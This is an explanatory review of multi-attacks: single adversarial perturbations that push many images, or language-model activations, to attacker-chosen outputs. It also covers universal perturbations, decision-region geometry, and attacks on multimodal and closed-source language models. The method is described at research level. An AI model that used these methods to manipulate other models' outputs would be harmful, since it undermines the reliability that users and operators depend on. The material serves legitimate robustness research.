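# Multi-attacks: one image perturbation that produces many chosen misclassifications

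## What is a multi-attack, and how is one found?

A multi-attack is a single pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel many pictures at once, each as a different class that the attacker chose in advance. It is a kind of adversarial perturbation, a small computed change to an input that makes a model misclassify it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial perturbations in 2013, and Stanislav Fort described and named multi-attacks in an August 2023 paper. In Fort's experiments, one pattern controlled the classifier's labels for more than a hundred images. From such results, he estimated that every image is surrounded by something like 10^100 class regions, which are areas of pixel space where the classifier assigns a single label.

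### Pixels, logits and perturbations

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue). The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. If we treat a picture's numbers as coordinates, the picture is a point in a "pixel space" with one dimension for each number, and editing the picture moves the point.

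A classifier is a function f that takes such a point and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The label of an image X is the class with the highest logit, written argmax f(X). The classifier divides pixel space into class regions, with a decision boundary wherever the label changes. An adversarial perturbation P is a short move from X to X + P that crosses such a boundary. An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, while a targeted attack must end in a particular one, called the target class.

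The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ norm of 1, the maximum, but an L2 norm of only about 1.7. Shifting all 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture by 8/255, which most people would not notice, gives an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12.

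The 8/255 limit is the usual one for L∞ attacks. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each brightness value can change by at most eight steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, and all ten were tested against CIFAR-10 attacks of this size. The usual limit varies with the dataset. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, but 4/255 for ImageNet.

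### One perturbation, many targets

Take n images X₁ to Xₙ and choose a target class for each, c₁* to cₙ*. The perturbation P is a multi-attack if

argmax f(Xᵢ + P) = cᵢ* for every i from 1 to n.

The targets may all differ, but P is the same in every line. Fort illustrates this with photographs of a cat, a tortoise and a house. An ordinary targeted attack would compute a separate perturbation for each photograph. A multi-attack adds the same P to all three, and the classifier assigns them to three unrelated classes.

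Adding P to every image leaves the distances and directions between them unchanged, because (X₁ + P) − (X₂ + P) = X₁ − X₂. The n points therefore move through pixel space together, and the attacker is looking for a position where each one lies in the region of its own target class. Two identical images can never reach different targets, and two nearly identical ones can do so only if the network's output changes steeply over the small gap between them. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into internal features. The encoder can stretch the distance between two images by at most some fixed factor. If the targets require features further apart than that, no suitable perturbation exists.

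A single perturbation P may work even on dissimilar images because it has many more adjustable numbers than conditions to meet. With 1,000 classes, each image imposes 999 conditions, since its target's logit has to exceed every other logit. The cat, the tortoise and the house together impose 2,997 conditions, and P has 150,528 adjustable numbers. This does not guarantee a solution, because logits are not linear in the pixels and P should stay small, but it makes multi-attacks less surprising.

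### The search

Fort's procedure is the standard targeted attack with one change. He draws a random target class for each image and keeps these targets fixed throughout. He then optimizes only P, without changing the network's weights or the images.

The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the target class a low probability. The logits first become probabilities: exponentiate each one and divide by the sum. Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives the cat photograph logits of 5 for cat, 3 for tortoise and 1 for house. The probabilities come out at about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the target is house, the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of that last probability, about 4.1. Once the classifier gives house a probability of 0.9, the penalty is down to 0.1. For a multi-attack the loss is the average over all n images:

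L(P) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ* | Xᵢ + P).

The next step is to compute the gradient of L, which shows how quickly, and in which direction, the loss changes as each number in P changes. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, works backwards through the classifier to compute a gradient at the pixels of each perturbed image. Since P enters every sum Xᵢ + P in the same way, the gradient for P is the average of these n gradients. If brightening a pixel lowers the penalty for the cat image and raises it equally for the house image, the two contributions cancel and P hardly changes there. Images already classified as their targets with high confidence add almost nothing to the average because their penalty is nearly flat, so the remaining images dominate it.

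Fort then updates P using Adam, a common optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam keeps running averages of each number's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale the update, so each number in P moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small its raw gradient. The forward pass, loss, gradient and update then repeat. An image counts as a success when its target has the highest logit. This is a weaker requirement than a low loss, because the target's logit may be only slightly higher than the next highest.

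Cross-entropy alone does not penalize a large P. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, about three Adam steps in the same direction at this learning rate are enough to reach the 8/255 limit for a pixel. Keeping a multi-attack within a stated limit therefore requires either enforcing the limit separately, for instance by clipping P after each step, or stopping early and measuring the size of the resulting P.

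Fort also varies the resolution of P. He adds P to the images on a coarser grid, such as 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarges the sum to 224 by 224 before passing it to the classifier. At 32 by 32, P has 3,072 free numbers instead of 150,528, and each controls a patch of roughly seven by seven input pixels. Enlargement is a smooth operation, so gradients can still pass back through it. The experimenter can therefore change how many numbers the attack can adjust without changing the network.

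This method requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can run backpropagation through them. This is easy with a downloadable model. If a service returns only labels, the attacker would have to estimate the gradients from many queries, or compute P on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

### Universal perturbations and their variants

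Using one perturbation for many images predates the multi-attack. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector, within a size limit, that changes the label of most natural images, including images not used to compute it. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images in turn. If the current vector doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra perturbation that moves the image to a decision boundary, then projects the total back inside the limit. With 10,000 images and an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the vectors changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. For one network, a vector computed from 500 images changed the label of more than 30% of the validation set.

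A universal perturbation of this kind is not designed to produce particular new labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that most images were nevertheless given one of a few "dominant labels". They suspected that these classes occupy large parts of pixel space.

Targeted universal perturbations fix the outcome, but they send every image to the same class. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) computes them with a method very close to Fort's on paper. It minimizes the average cross-entropy over a set of K images, but with a single target t where Fort has a separate cᵢ* for each image. At K = 1 this is an ordinary targeted attack, and at large K it becomes universal. Park and colleagues also perturbed training images towards random target classes, relabelled them with those targets, trained new networks on the result and tested these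 on normal images in ten classes. Accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation was made for one image, 34.3% when it was shared by 16 and 19.1% when it was shared by 256. Shared perturbations evidently contain less of the faint class-related signal that single-image ones use. Whether this also holds when a shared perturbation has many different targets is an open question, since Park and colleagues always used one target at a time.

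Research on single-target attacks has since extended to commercial systems. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes a perturbation using a group of accessible image encoders. Whatever picture it is added to, the perturbation pushes closed multimodal models, which take both images and text, towards one chosen target image.

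Two methods from 2020 restrict which images a universal perturbation affects. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, attack only a chosen group of classes and do not specify the resulting labels. In one CIFAR-10 test, the perturbation cut accuracy by 81 percentage points on five chosen classes and by 10 on the other five. The loss had to account for the other classes, because optimizing on the chosen classes alone reduced accuracy on the rest almost as much in a CIFAR-100 test. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also choose the resulting label, so that photocopiers, for example, are classified as castles while other objects mostly keep their labels. For two ImageNet networks, an average of about 73% of source-class images were classified as the intended class, as were 14% to 17% of the images that should have kept their labels.

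*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) deals with classifiers that give one picture several labels at once, such as road, person and vehicle. An attacker may want to flip any combination of these labels, and 25 labels already allow more than 53,000 sets of five. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore train one perturbation per label, rather than one per combination, so that any selection of them still works when added together. Their attack targets the same set of labels in every picture, whereas a multi-attack gives each picture its own target class.

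A multi-attack is not designed to work on images outside its list. The loss includes only the n known images, so the search does not select for a P that works on others. With random targets, it is unclear what working on other images would even mean, because no rule connects an image to its target. A new photograph of a cat, for example, has no assigned class. Li and colleagues accordingly describe Fort's perturbation as effective only within its training set.

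Their own attack supplies the missing rule by assigning a target to each kind of scene. They fit one perturbation to example images of each kind and test it on new ones. The models are multimodal language models that answer in text, and the attack succeeds only if the model produces the target sentence word for word. The perturbation is a visible border six pixels wide, or four small corner patches, so the results are not directly comparable with those of attacks that make faint changes across the whole image. With the border, the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL on unseen ImageNet images in 93% of cases with two targets, 66% with five and 31% with nine. When fitted to only 50 frames from driving videos, the attack succeeded against another model, InternVL3, on 100% of those frames and 61% of new ones.

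## How many images can one perturbation control, and what changes the number?

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) tested perturbations on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with no limit on their size. One perturbation could make the classifier assign the chosen label to every image in a batch of about 160. In larger batches, one perturbation could do this for several hundred images, but not for all of them.

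### The main experiment

The classifier was a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fort enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and drew a random target class for each. The classifier would assign an unperturbed image its target class about once in a thousand cases, so chance accounts for roughly one success in a batch of 1,024.

One experiment tested eight batch sizes from 96 to 1,024 images, with 200 optimization steps each. With about 160 images or fewer, every image reached its target. With 192 or more, some images missed their targets, although larger batches still produced more successes in total. In a longer run of 1,000 steps on 1,024 images, 483 (47%) reached their targets.

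Both figures only approximate n_max, the largest number of images that one perturbation can send to their target classes. Fort points out that counts from the big batch may be too high. The loss is an average over all the images, so the search can reduce it by moving the easy images and by further lowering the loss of images that have already reached their targets. The 483 successes are therefore partly a selection of easy cases, and an attacker who needed 483 particular images could not count on the same result. The figure of 160 may be too low, because the search used only 200 steps of an off-the-shelf optimizer. All of Fort's experiments took only hours on a single GPU, and 192 images might all have reached their targets with more steps. For a list of images fixed in advance, the experiments show that n_max is at least 160 but do not establish a maximum.

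The counts also describe only one network. Fort mentions a smaller one, ResNet18, in his set-up but gives no separate numbers for it.

### How large the perturbations are

Fort calls a multi-attack "small" in his summary, but he also writes that the L∞ norms are "still pretty large compared to the standard 8/255". His plots suggest how large, extending to an L∞ norm of about 120 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale for the 200-step runs, fifteen times the usual limit, and to 400 for the 1,000-step runs, more than the full range from black to white. The largest values come from coarse, low-resolution perturbations, but Fort's update rule has no step that keeps pixels within the valid range. An image with a brightness of 300 can be fed to the network as numbers, but an ordinary image file can't store it.

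The L2 norms look less extreme. Fort divides them by the L2 norm of an all-white image, which gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, the usual limit, would give a ratio of about 0.03. The plots extend to about 0.07 for the 200-step runs and to 0.25 for the 1,000-step runs. At 200 steps, then, the typical change was at most a little over twice the usual limit, though some individual pixels moved much further.

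Fort doesn't report how many images one perturbation could control within 8/255. The number could be well below 160. He suggests future work on fast algorithms for finding minimal multi-attacks.

### Resolution

A higher-resolution perturbation controls more images. The table gives Fort's counts for five grid resolutions, all with the same network and after 1,000 steps on 1,024 images. It also gives the number of adjustable values in the perturbation per success.

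| Resolution | Adjustable numbers | Images sent to their targets | Adjustable numbers per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 6 ± 1 | 128 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 51 ± 1 | 60 |
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 148 ± 2 | 64 |
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 328 ± 7 | 115 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 483 ± 5 | 312 |

Judging by eye, Fort suggests that the number of successes grows linearly with the logarithm of the resolution, which would mean that each doubling adds the same number of images. The last two doublings roughly fit this, adding 180 and 155, but the step from 16 to 32 pixels adds only 45. This may be partly because a 16-pixel grid also blurs the photographs themselves.

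The right-hand column shows whether controlling each image takes a fixed quantity of adjustable numbers. This holds well between 32 and 56 pixels, but above that, extra pixels help less and less. A 224-pixel perturbation has sixteen times as many adjustable numbers as a 56-pixel one, but controls only about three times as many images. Neighbouring pixels at high resolution may be partly redundant to the network, 1,000 steps may have been too few to make full use of the extra numbers, or the remaining images in the batch may have been the difficult ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

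In independent work, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of resolution on ordinary attacks, which perturb one image at a time. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* scaled high-resolution photographs down to several smaller sizes, changing the number of pixels while keeping the content the same. Across a range of networks, including some built to resist attacks, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. Choosing the target class required only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the gap narrowed at higher resolutions. This second result is relevant to multi-attacks because they must produce a chosen class for every image.

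The cause is less clear. A popular explanation relies on concentration of measure, which means that in a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a large enough share of the space. Theorems based on this property imply that an image would always have some other class nearby if each class spread fairly evenly through pixel space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured real image classes and found that the share of the space they occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution grows. The theorems then no longer guarantee that adversarial examples exist, yet attacks still became easier. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is responsible.

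### Noise, noisy copies and random labels

The content of the photographs seems to matter very little. Fort replaced the 1,024 images with random noise of the same average brightness and spread, then ran the attack for 200 steps. In two runs of each kind, the success curves for noise and photographs looked alike. But the photographs were enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, which differ from those the network learned from. Sharp ImageNet photographs that the network recognizes with high confidence might be harder to attack, and Fort does not report how many of them one perturbation can control.

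The images must differ enough from one another for the attack to work. Fort made 64 copies of a single image, added separate Gaussian noise to each, and looked for one perturbation that would make the network assign them to 64 random classes. With faint noise, the copies were practically identical and the attack failed. As the noise grew, more of them reached their targets. At a standard deviation of about 0.3, the attack did as well on the noisy copies as on 64 distinct images after the same 20 steps. That is nearly a third of the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. By then, the probability of the image's original class had dropped to effectively zero. The result was about the same at every resolution he tried. Copies that the network still classifies the same way are thus much harder to separate than unrelated images.

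The network's training also changes the number. Fort trained one ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with the labels randomly shuffled. A large network can memorize shuffled labels completely, but it has to learn them image by image because pictures with the same label no longer have anything in common. Fort then attacked 128 images at 32 by 32 pixels for 500 steps. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack. More images reached their targets at a given perturbation size, and the final count was higher, though it stayed below 100 for both networks. With ten classes, about 13 of the 128 images would match their targets by chance.

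Memorizing arbitrary labels may force a network to draw many more boundaries between similar images, which gives the attacker more regions to target. Averaging the outputs of several networks instead lowered the number of successful attacks.

### Lines and planes through a single image

Fort also used the method to arrange classes around one starting image X₀. Instead of adding P to many pictures, he added multiples of it to a single picture:

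X₀ + P, X₀ + 2P, X₀ + 3P, and so on.

These points lie on a straight line through pixel space, and each has its own target class. The search is the same as before, except that a change to P moves the fifth point five times as far as the first, so the fifth point's gradient counts five times as much.

Adding an optimized perturbation P to a picture of an aeroplane made the network classify it as a nematode. Adding 2P made it a kuvasz (a breed of dog), 3P a hamster, 4P a tandem bicycle and 5P a fire engine. The optimization covered only whole multiples of P, but the network mostly gave fractional multiples the class of the nearest whole multiple. A second perturbation, added to a picture of a container ship, produced ten chosen classes in ten steps.

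The target class can also be the same at every multiple of the perturbation. Fort optimized a perturbation P so that the network classified a picture of a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, as a nematode at every multiple from P to 60P. The nematode label held until about 160P. At such multiples the added pattern probably overwhelms the duck, so the network may be classifying P itself.

With two perturbations, Pₓ and Pᵧ, the line becomes a plane. Each point X₀ + αPₓ + βPᵧ is like a pixel whose colour is its target class. Fort chose targets for 288 points around a picture of a biplane. On the plane, points labelled "laptop" spell AGI and points labelled "turtle" outline a tortoise, against a background of "daisy". The idea came from Ivan Skorokhodov and Mikhail Burtsev, who in 2019 found planes in a network's weight space where the loss traces shapes such as a bat or Saturn.

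These 288 points are not directly comparable with the 160 photographs, so they don't show that the limit is higher. In the main experiment, the differences between the images are fixed, and P can only shift them all together. On the plane, Pₓ and Pᵧ also determine how far apart the points lie, so the search can spread them out until the network assigns them different classes. The drawing also needs only three classes, and many neighbouring points share one. The drawing does show that an attacker can prescribe a detailed arrangement of labels, but it doesn't show how close together the points in such an arrangement can be.

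### The same attack on language models

An experimenter has little control over the size of an image classifier's output, because the number of classes is fixed. Four months after the multi-attack paper, Fort (2023) moved to language models, where the output can be as long as the experimenter likes. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) reports the results for eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

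A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, for further processing. Fort's attack changes these numbers directly, not the text, to make the model continue a prompt with a chosen string of random tokens. As with images, Fort optimizes the perturbation with Adam, here for 300 steps. The procedure doesn't limit the perturbation's size.

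The length of text that the attacker can control follows a simple rule:

t_max = κfa/n

- t_max is the length of the target text, in tokens, at which the attack gets half of the tokens right.
- a is the number of tokens at the start of the prompt whose activations the attacker can change.
- f is the fraction of the numbers in those activations that the attacker can change.
- n is the number of different prompts that the same perturbation has to work on, each with its own target text.
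- κ, the "attack multiplier", is a constant measured separately for each model.

In a multi-attack, one perturbation controls n inputs. If it controls four prompts, the four target texts have to share the same adjustable numbers, so each text should be a quarter as long as the target text for a single prompt.

Take Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. From twelve combinations of a, f and n, Fort estimates a κ of 128.4 ± 3.7. If the attacker changes all the activations of one token (a = 1, f = 1) and wants to control four prompts (n = 4), the rule predicts 128.4 × 1 × 1 / 4, or about 32 tokens for each prompt. The measured value was 33.9. The other measurements with a single attacked token are close to the rule too:

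| Prompts (n) | Predicted t_max | Measured t_max | Measured total over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128.4 | 124.2 | 124 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 141 |
| 4 | 32.1 | 33.9 | 136 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 134 |

The total is nearly the same whether the attacker controls one long text or eight short ones. Fort's other estimate of κ for this model, 119.0 ± 2.9, uses only the eight combinations of a and n with f = 1. He describes κ as the number of tokens that the attacker can determine "exactly", which is too strong, because by his own definition only about half the tokens are correct at that length. An attacker could dictate only a shorter text without errors.

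Fort explains the rule by counting bits. Each token in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 activation numbers of 16 bits each, so an attacker who controls one token's activations controls 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits, and choosing 128.4 tokens takes about 2,005. The attacker therefore needs roughly 16 bits of input for every bit of output. On this view, adversarial attacks work because the input has far more dimensions than the output. An ImageNet classifier takes in 150,528 numbers and returns one of 1,000 classes, which takes about 10 bits to specify. A multi-attack uses some of the extra input dimensions to control many outputs with one perturbation.

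The best evidence for this explanation comes from varying the number of input dimensions in the same model. When Fort let the attacker change only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the activation numbers, the length of text it could control fell in proportion. He also tried replacing whole tokens in the prompt of a smaller model, Pythia-70M. A choice of token carries about 500 times fewer bits than a full set of activations, and the attacker's control fell by a factor of about 200. The two factors are fairly close for such a crude theory, given how different the attacks are.

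Across models, κ does not rise in proportion to the number of activations per token. Pythia-2.8B has more activations per token than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ, 104.9. Microsoft's Phi-1 has exactly as many as Pythia-1.4B, but its κ is only 42.8, a third as large. Fort's abstract gives the input needed per bit of output as about 16 to 25 bits, but Phi-1 needs 49. Something in how a model was trained or built must matter as well as dimension. The image results also depart from proportionality at high resolution, where the perturbation needed five times as many adjustable numbers per image at 224 pixels as at 32.

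### Reproductions and extensions

No other group appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 image experiments, even though Fort has released his code and the whole set takes hours on one GPU. So far, the figures of 160 and 483 come only from one researcher's work with one main network.

The nearest independent evidence is the visible-border attack by Li and colleagues. Their success rates confirm that one perturbation can produce several chosen outputs. They cannot confirm Fort's counts, because the models and the form of the perturbation are different and the attack has to work on new images.

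To explain how this happens inside a model, Li and colleagues approximate the features of a perturbed image as the sum of two parts. The first comes from the perturbation alone and is the same for every image, and the second is a smaller deflection that depends on the image's content. To test this on another model, LLaVA-1.5, they applied the perturbation to a blank image. The features of the perturbed photographs had all moved well away from the originals and formed a separate cluster for each kind of scene, and the blank image's features landed in the middle of them. The perturbation moves every image's features to the same distant region, and the remaining differences between the images decide which target each one reaches. If this is also true of Fort's perturbations, it would help to explain why noise worked as well for him as photographs, and why near-identical copies did not.

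## Does the result show that each image is surrounded by 10^100 class regions?

It does not. Fort's experiments show that adding the same perturbation to n images can produce an astronomical number of label patterns, depending on the perturbation, where a label pattern is the list of labels the n images receive. The number of class regions around any one image can be far smaller, and his results could hold even if each image had just one region of each class near it.

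### Where the figure comes from

Fort pictures an image X with N cells around it, within some distance. In each cell the network assigns one class with high confidence. A random perturbation v moves each of n images into one of the cells around it. With C classes, an image lands in its target class with probability 1/C, so all n images do so with probability (1/C)^n. If the N cells give the attacker N chances, some perturbation should work as long as

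N × (1/C)^n ≥ 1.

The largest n that satisfies this is n_max ≈ log N / log C. Solving for N gives

N ≈ C^n_max.

For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, controlling 100 images implies 1,000^100 = 10^300 regions, and controlling the 160 images of the main experiment implies 10^480. With ten classes, controlling 100 images implies 10^100. Fort writes all these counts as 10^O(100), which means only that the exponent is on the order of a hundred. He adds that the number of classes makes little difference to the order of magnitude, but going from ten classes to 1,000 triples the exponent, which for 100 images multiplies the number of regions by 10^200.

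The calculation makes three strong assumptions. It treats the surroundings of different images as independent, so that the class of X₁ + v does not help predict the class of X₂ + v. It treats all classes as equally likely, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations cause most images to be given one of a few dominant labels. It also allows the attacker one trial per region. Fort calls this a toy theory and asks for a more rigorous one.

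The inference fails at the assumption of one trial per region. A perturbation moves all n images together, and the label pattern changes whenever any one of them crosses a boundary. If each image has N regions around it, n images can have up to N^n combinations of regions, not N. With N^n trials, the condition becomes

N^n × (1/C)^n ≥ 1,

which holds as soon as N reaches C, however many images there are. Counting alone therefore requires about 1,000 regions around an ImageNet picture, one for each class.

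### A linear counterexample

The geometry of different images' regions determines whether one perturbation can combine them this freely. The following example, which is not from a published paper, shows that this is possible.

Suppose the classifier has two classes and is linear near each image. Adding the perturbation P changes the label of image i when gᵢ · P exceeds a threshold tᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the classifier's score at that image. Each image then has exactly two regions around it, one on each side of a flat boundary.

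Take two images and a perturbation with only two numbers, P = (p₁, p₂). Let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), with both thresholds at 1. Image 1 then responds only to p₁, and image 2 only to p₂:

| Perturbation | Label of image 1 | Label of image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | unchanged | unchanged |
| (2, 0) | changed | unchanged |
| (0, 2) | unchanged | changed |
| (2, 2) | changed | changed |

The lines p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1 cut the plane of perturbations into four quadrants, one for each label pattern. There are only two regions around each image, but the formula gives four when C = 2 and n_max = 2.

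The same thing happens with more images. If the vectors g₁ to gₙ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the attacker can choose P to give the n dot products any values, and so can produce any of the 2^n label patterns. For 100 images that is about 10^30 patterns, but each image still has two regions around it.

With 1,000 classes, the 999 conditions for each image depend on 999 score differences. If the gradients of all these differences are linearly independent, a full-resolution perturbation has enough adjustable numbers to set them freely for 150 images. The attacker could then produce 1,000^150 = 10^450 label patterns, although each image has only 1,000 regions around it. It is probably a coincidence that 150 is so close to the 160 images in the main experiment. An attack can control more images than this count guarantees, because a target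 class needs only the highest score, not an exact value. At 32 by 32 pixels, the same count guarantees three images, but Fort's search controlled 51.

The closest published relative of this example is in work by Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They consider m flat boundaries that cut a d-dimensional space into cells, and they identify each cell by the side of each boundary on which it lies. The largest possible number of cells is

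(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d),

which equals 2^m if d is at least m. Twenty boundaries can thus make more than a million cells. Shamir and colleagues apply this to the pixel space of a single image. For a multi-attack, the same formula describes the space of perturbations, with one boundary for each image and one cell for each label pattern. It also shows how the patterns run out. Three lines in a plane make seven cells, not eight, so a perturbation with two adjustable numbers cannot produce every pattern for three images. In this model the limit on n comes from the number of adjustable numbers, which fits the finding that finer perturbations control more images.

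Shamir and colleagues also found that an attacker can reach every class from one image by adjusting only a few numbers. They attacked a network that sorts 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they could make the network classify an image as any other digit with high confidence. Their theory predicts that an attacker must change roughly one pixel per class, provided that pixel values may go outside the normal brightness range.

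### What the linear model predicts about size

The smallest perturbation that changes one image's label in this model has an L2 norm of t/‖g‖, the threshold divided by the length of the gradient. Suppose that n images have orthogonal gradients of equal length and the same threshold. The smallest perturbation that changes all n labels is the sum of the n separate perturbations, which are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem its norm is √n × t/‖g‖. Changing the labels of 100 images therefore takes a perturbation 10 times as long as the one needed for a single image, and changing 160 takes one about 12.6 times as long.

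The model also shows how much harder it is to separate similar images. Suppose the attacker wants image 1 to pass the threshold by a margin m and image 2 to stay below it by the same margin. Subtracting one condition from the other gives (g₁ − g₂) · P ≥ 2m, and so

‖P‖ ≥ 2m / ‖g₁ − g₂‖.

If both gradients have length 1 but differ by only 0.01, a margin of 0.1 requires a perturbation with a norm of at least 20. This would explain why Fort could not use one perturbation to move slightly noisy copies of one picture into different classes. His own theory can also explain it, because the class regions around near-identical copies are not independent.

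The linear model needs a network whose gradient differs from image to image but stays roughly constant near each one. If the whole classifier were a single linear function, every image would have the same gradient, and P would shift all their scores by the same amount. There is good evidence that real networks are close to linear over short distances. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let an attack change only a random subset of an image's numbers. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the success rate depended on

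ε × √(dim V / dim X),

where ε is the L2 limit, dim V is how many numbers the attack may change and dim X is how many the image has. An attacker who can change only a quarter of the numbers thus needs twice the perturbation size. Godfrey and colleagues derive this rule from a simple linear model.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves lower bounds, for two-class classifiers, on the share of images that an attack restricted to a few dimensions can flip. The bounds depend on how much of the gradient lies within those dimensions and on the score divided by the gradient's length, which corresponds to t/‖g‖ above. However, Fort's perturbations were much larger than ordinary attacks, and a network may be far from linear over such distances. The linear example therefore shows that the number of regions can't be inferred from n_max, but it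 doesn't establish how many regions surround a real image.

### Are class regions in many pieces?

Experiments on real networks suggest that each class forms one large connected region rather than many separate ones. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths within a class between pairs of images that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, assigned to that class. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it back into the class with the smallest possible change, and repeats the procedure on both halves.

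They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, and the algorithm always found a path. In the first setting, both ends were ordinary photographs. In the second, one end was a photograph from a different class, adversarially perturbed so that the classifier put it in the same class as the other end. In the third, that end was perturbed random noise. The second setting matters most here because, if adversarial examples lay in separate pockets, the algorithm should often have failed to find a path from the perturbed photograph to a genuine member of the class.

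The regions are not simple in shape, though. A random mixture of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. The method is also limited because it checks only sample points along each path, and a thousand successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested surfaces instead of paths. They joined four images of the same class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that stays in the class. Their program divides the surface into patches and moves stray corners back into the class. It accepts a patch if every sampled point has the right label, or if the patch's corners have the right label and differ by no more than about half a brightness step per pixel. The program filled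 all 6,000 loops they tried in six ImageNet models. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill loops around holes at least as large as that half-step threshold, but it missed smaller holes.

This makes large tunnels through a class region less likely, but it is weak evidence about small pockets. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a surface can easily bend around an isolated pocket of another class, just as a string in an ordinary room can pass around a ball. The paths to adversarial images are therefore better evidence about how many pieces a class region has. Both experiments support Swaminathan and Akgün's more modest conclusion that a boundary can be very close to an image without the class region being fragmented.

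The paths found by Fawzi and colleagues are strong evidence against 10^100 separate islands in pixel space, but they leave open how many pieces lie close to a given image. Fort's N counts regions within some distance of an image, and a region that is connected overall can still enter a small neighbourhood in many separate pieces. Similarly, a small box placed among a tree's branches may contain dozens of twigs that join only outside the box. The paths run to a different photograph and may leave the neighbourhood of the original at once, so they may not show whether the pieces near it join within that neighbourhood.

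### How many directions lead to an error?

Researchers have also counted the orthogonal directions around single images in which a small perturbation changes the label. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave an early estimate of about 44 such directions per image, on average, for a network trained on handwritten digits. About 25 of these also fooled a second network.

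In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) dispute these figures. The earlier method clipped pixel values to the valid range after choosing the directions, which changed the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues checked 100 images of digits and found no pair of clipped directions that was still exactly orthogonal.

Their own method keeps the directions orthogonal and the pixels valid throughout. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on. The search found 50 directions for every image before the researchers stopped it. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the increase in the first few directions. They also tried random directions between the 50 and usually found the boundary at similar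 distances.

They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, which learns from images perturbed to fool it. The table gives each network's accuracy after perturbations of a given L2 length, along the closest direction and along the tenth. Without perturbations, the ordinary network's accuracy was 95% and the adversarially trained network's was 91%.

| L2 length | Ordinary network, closest direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
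|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
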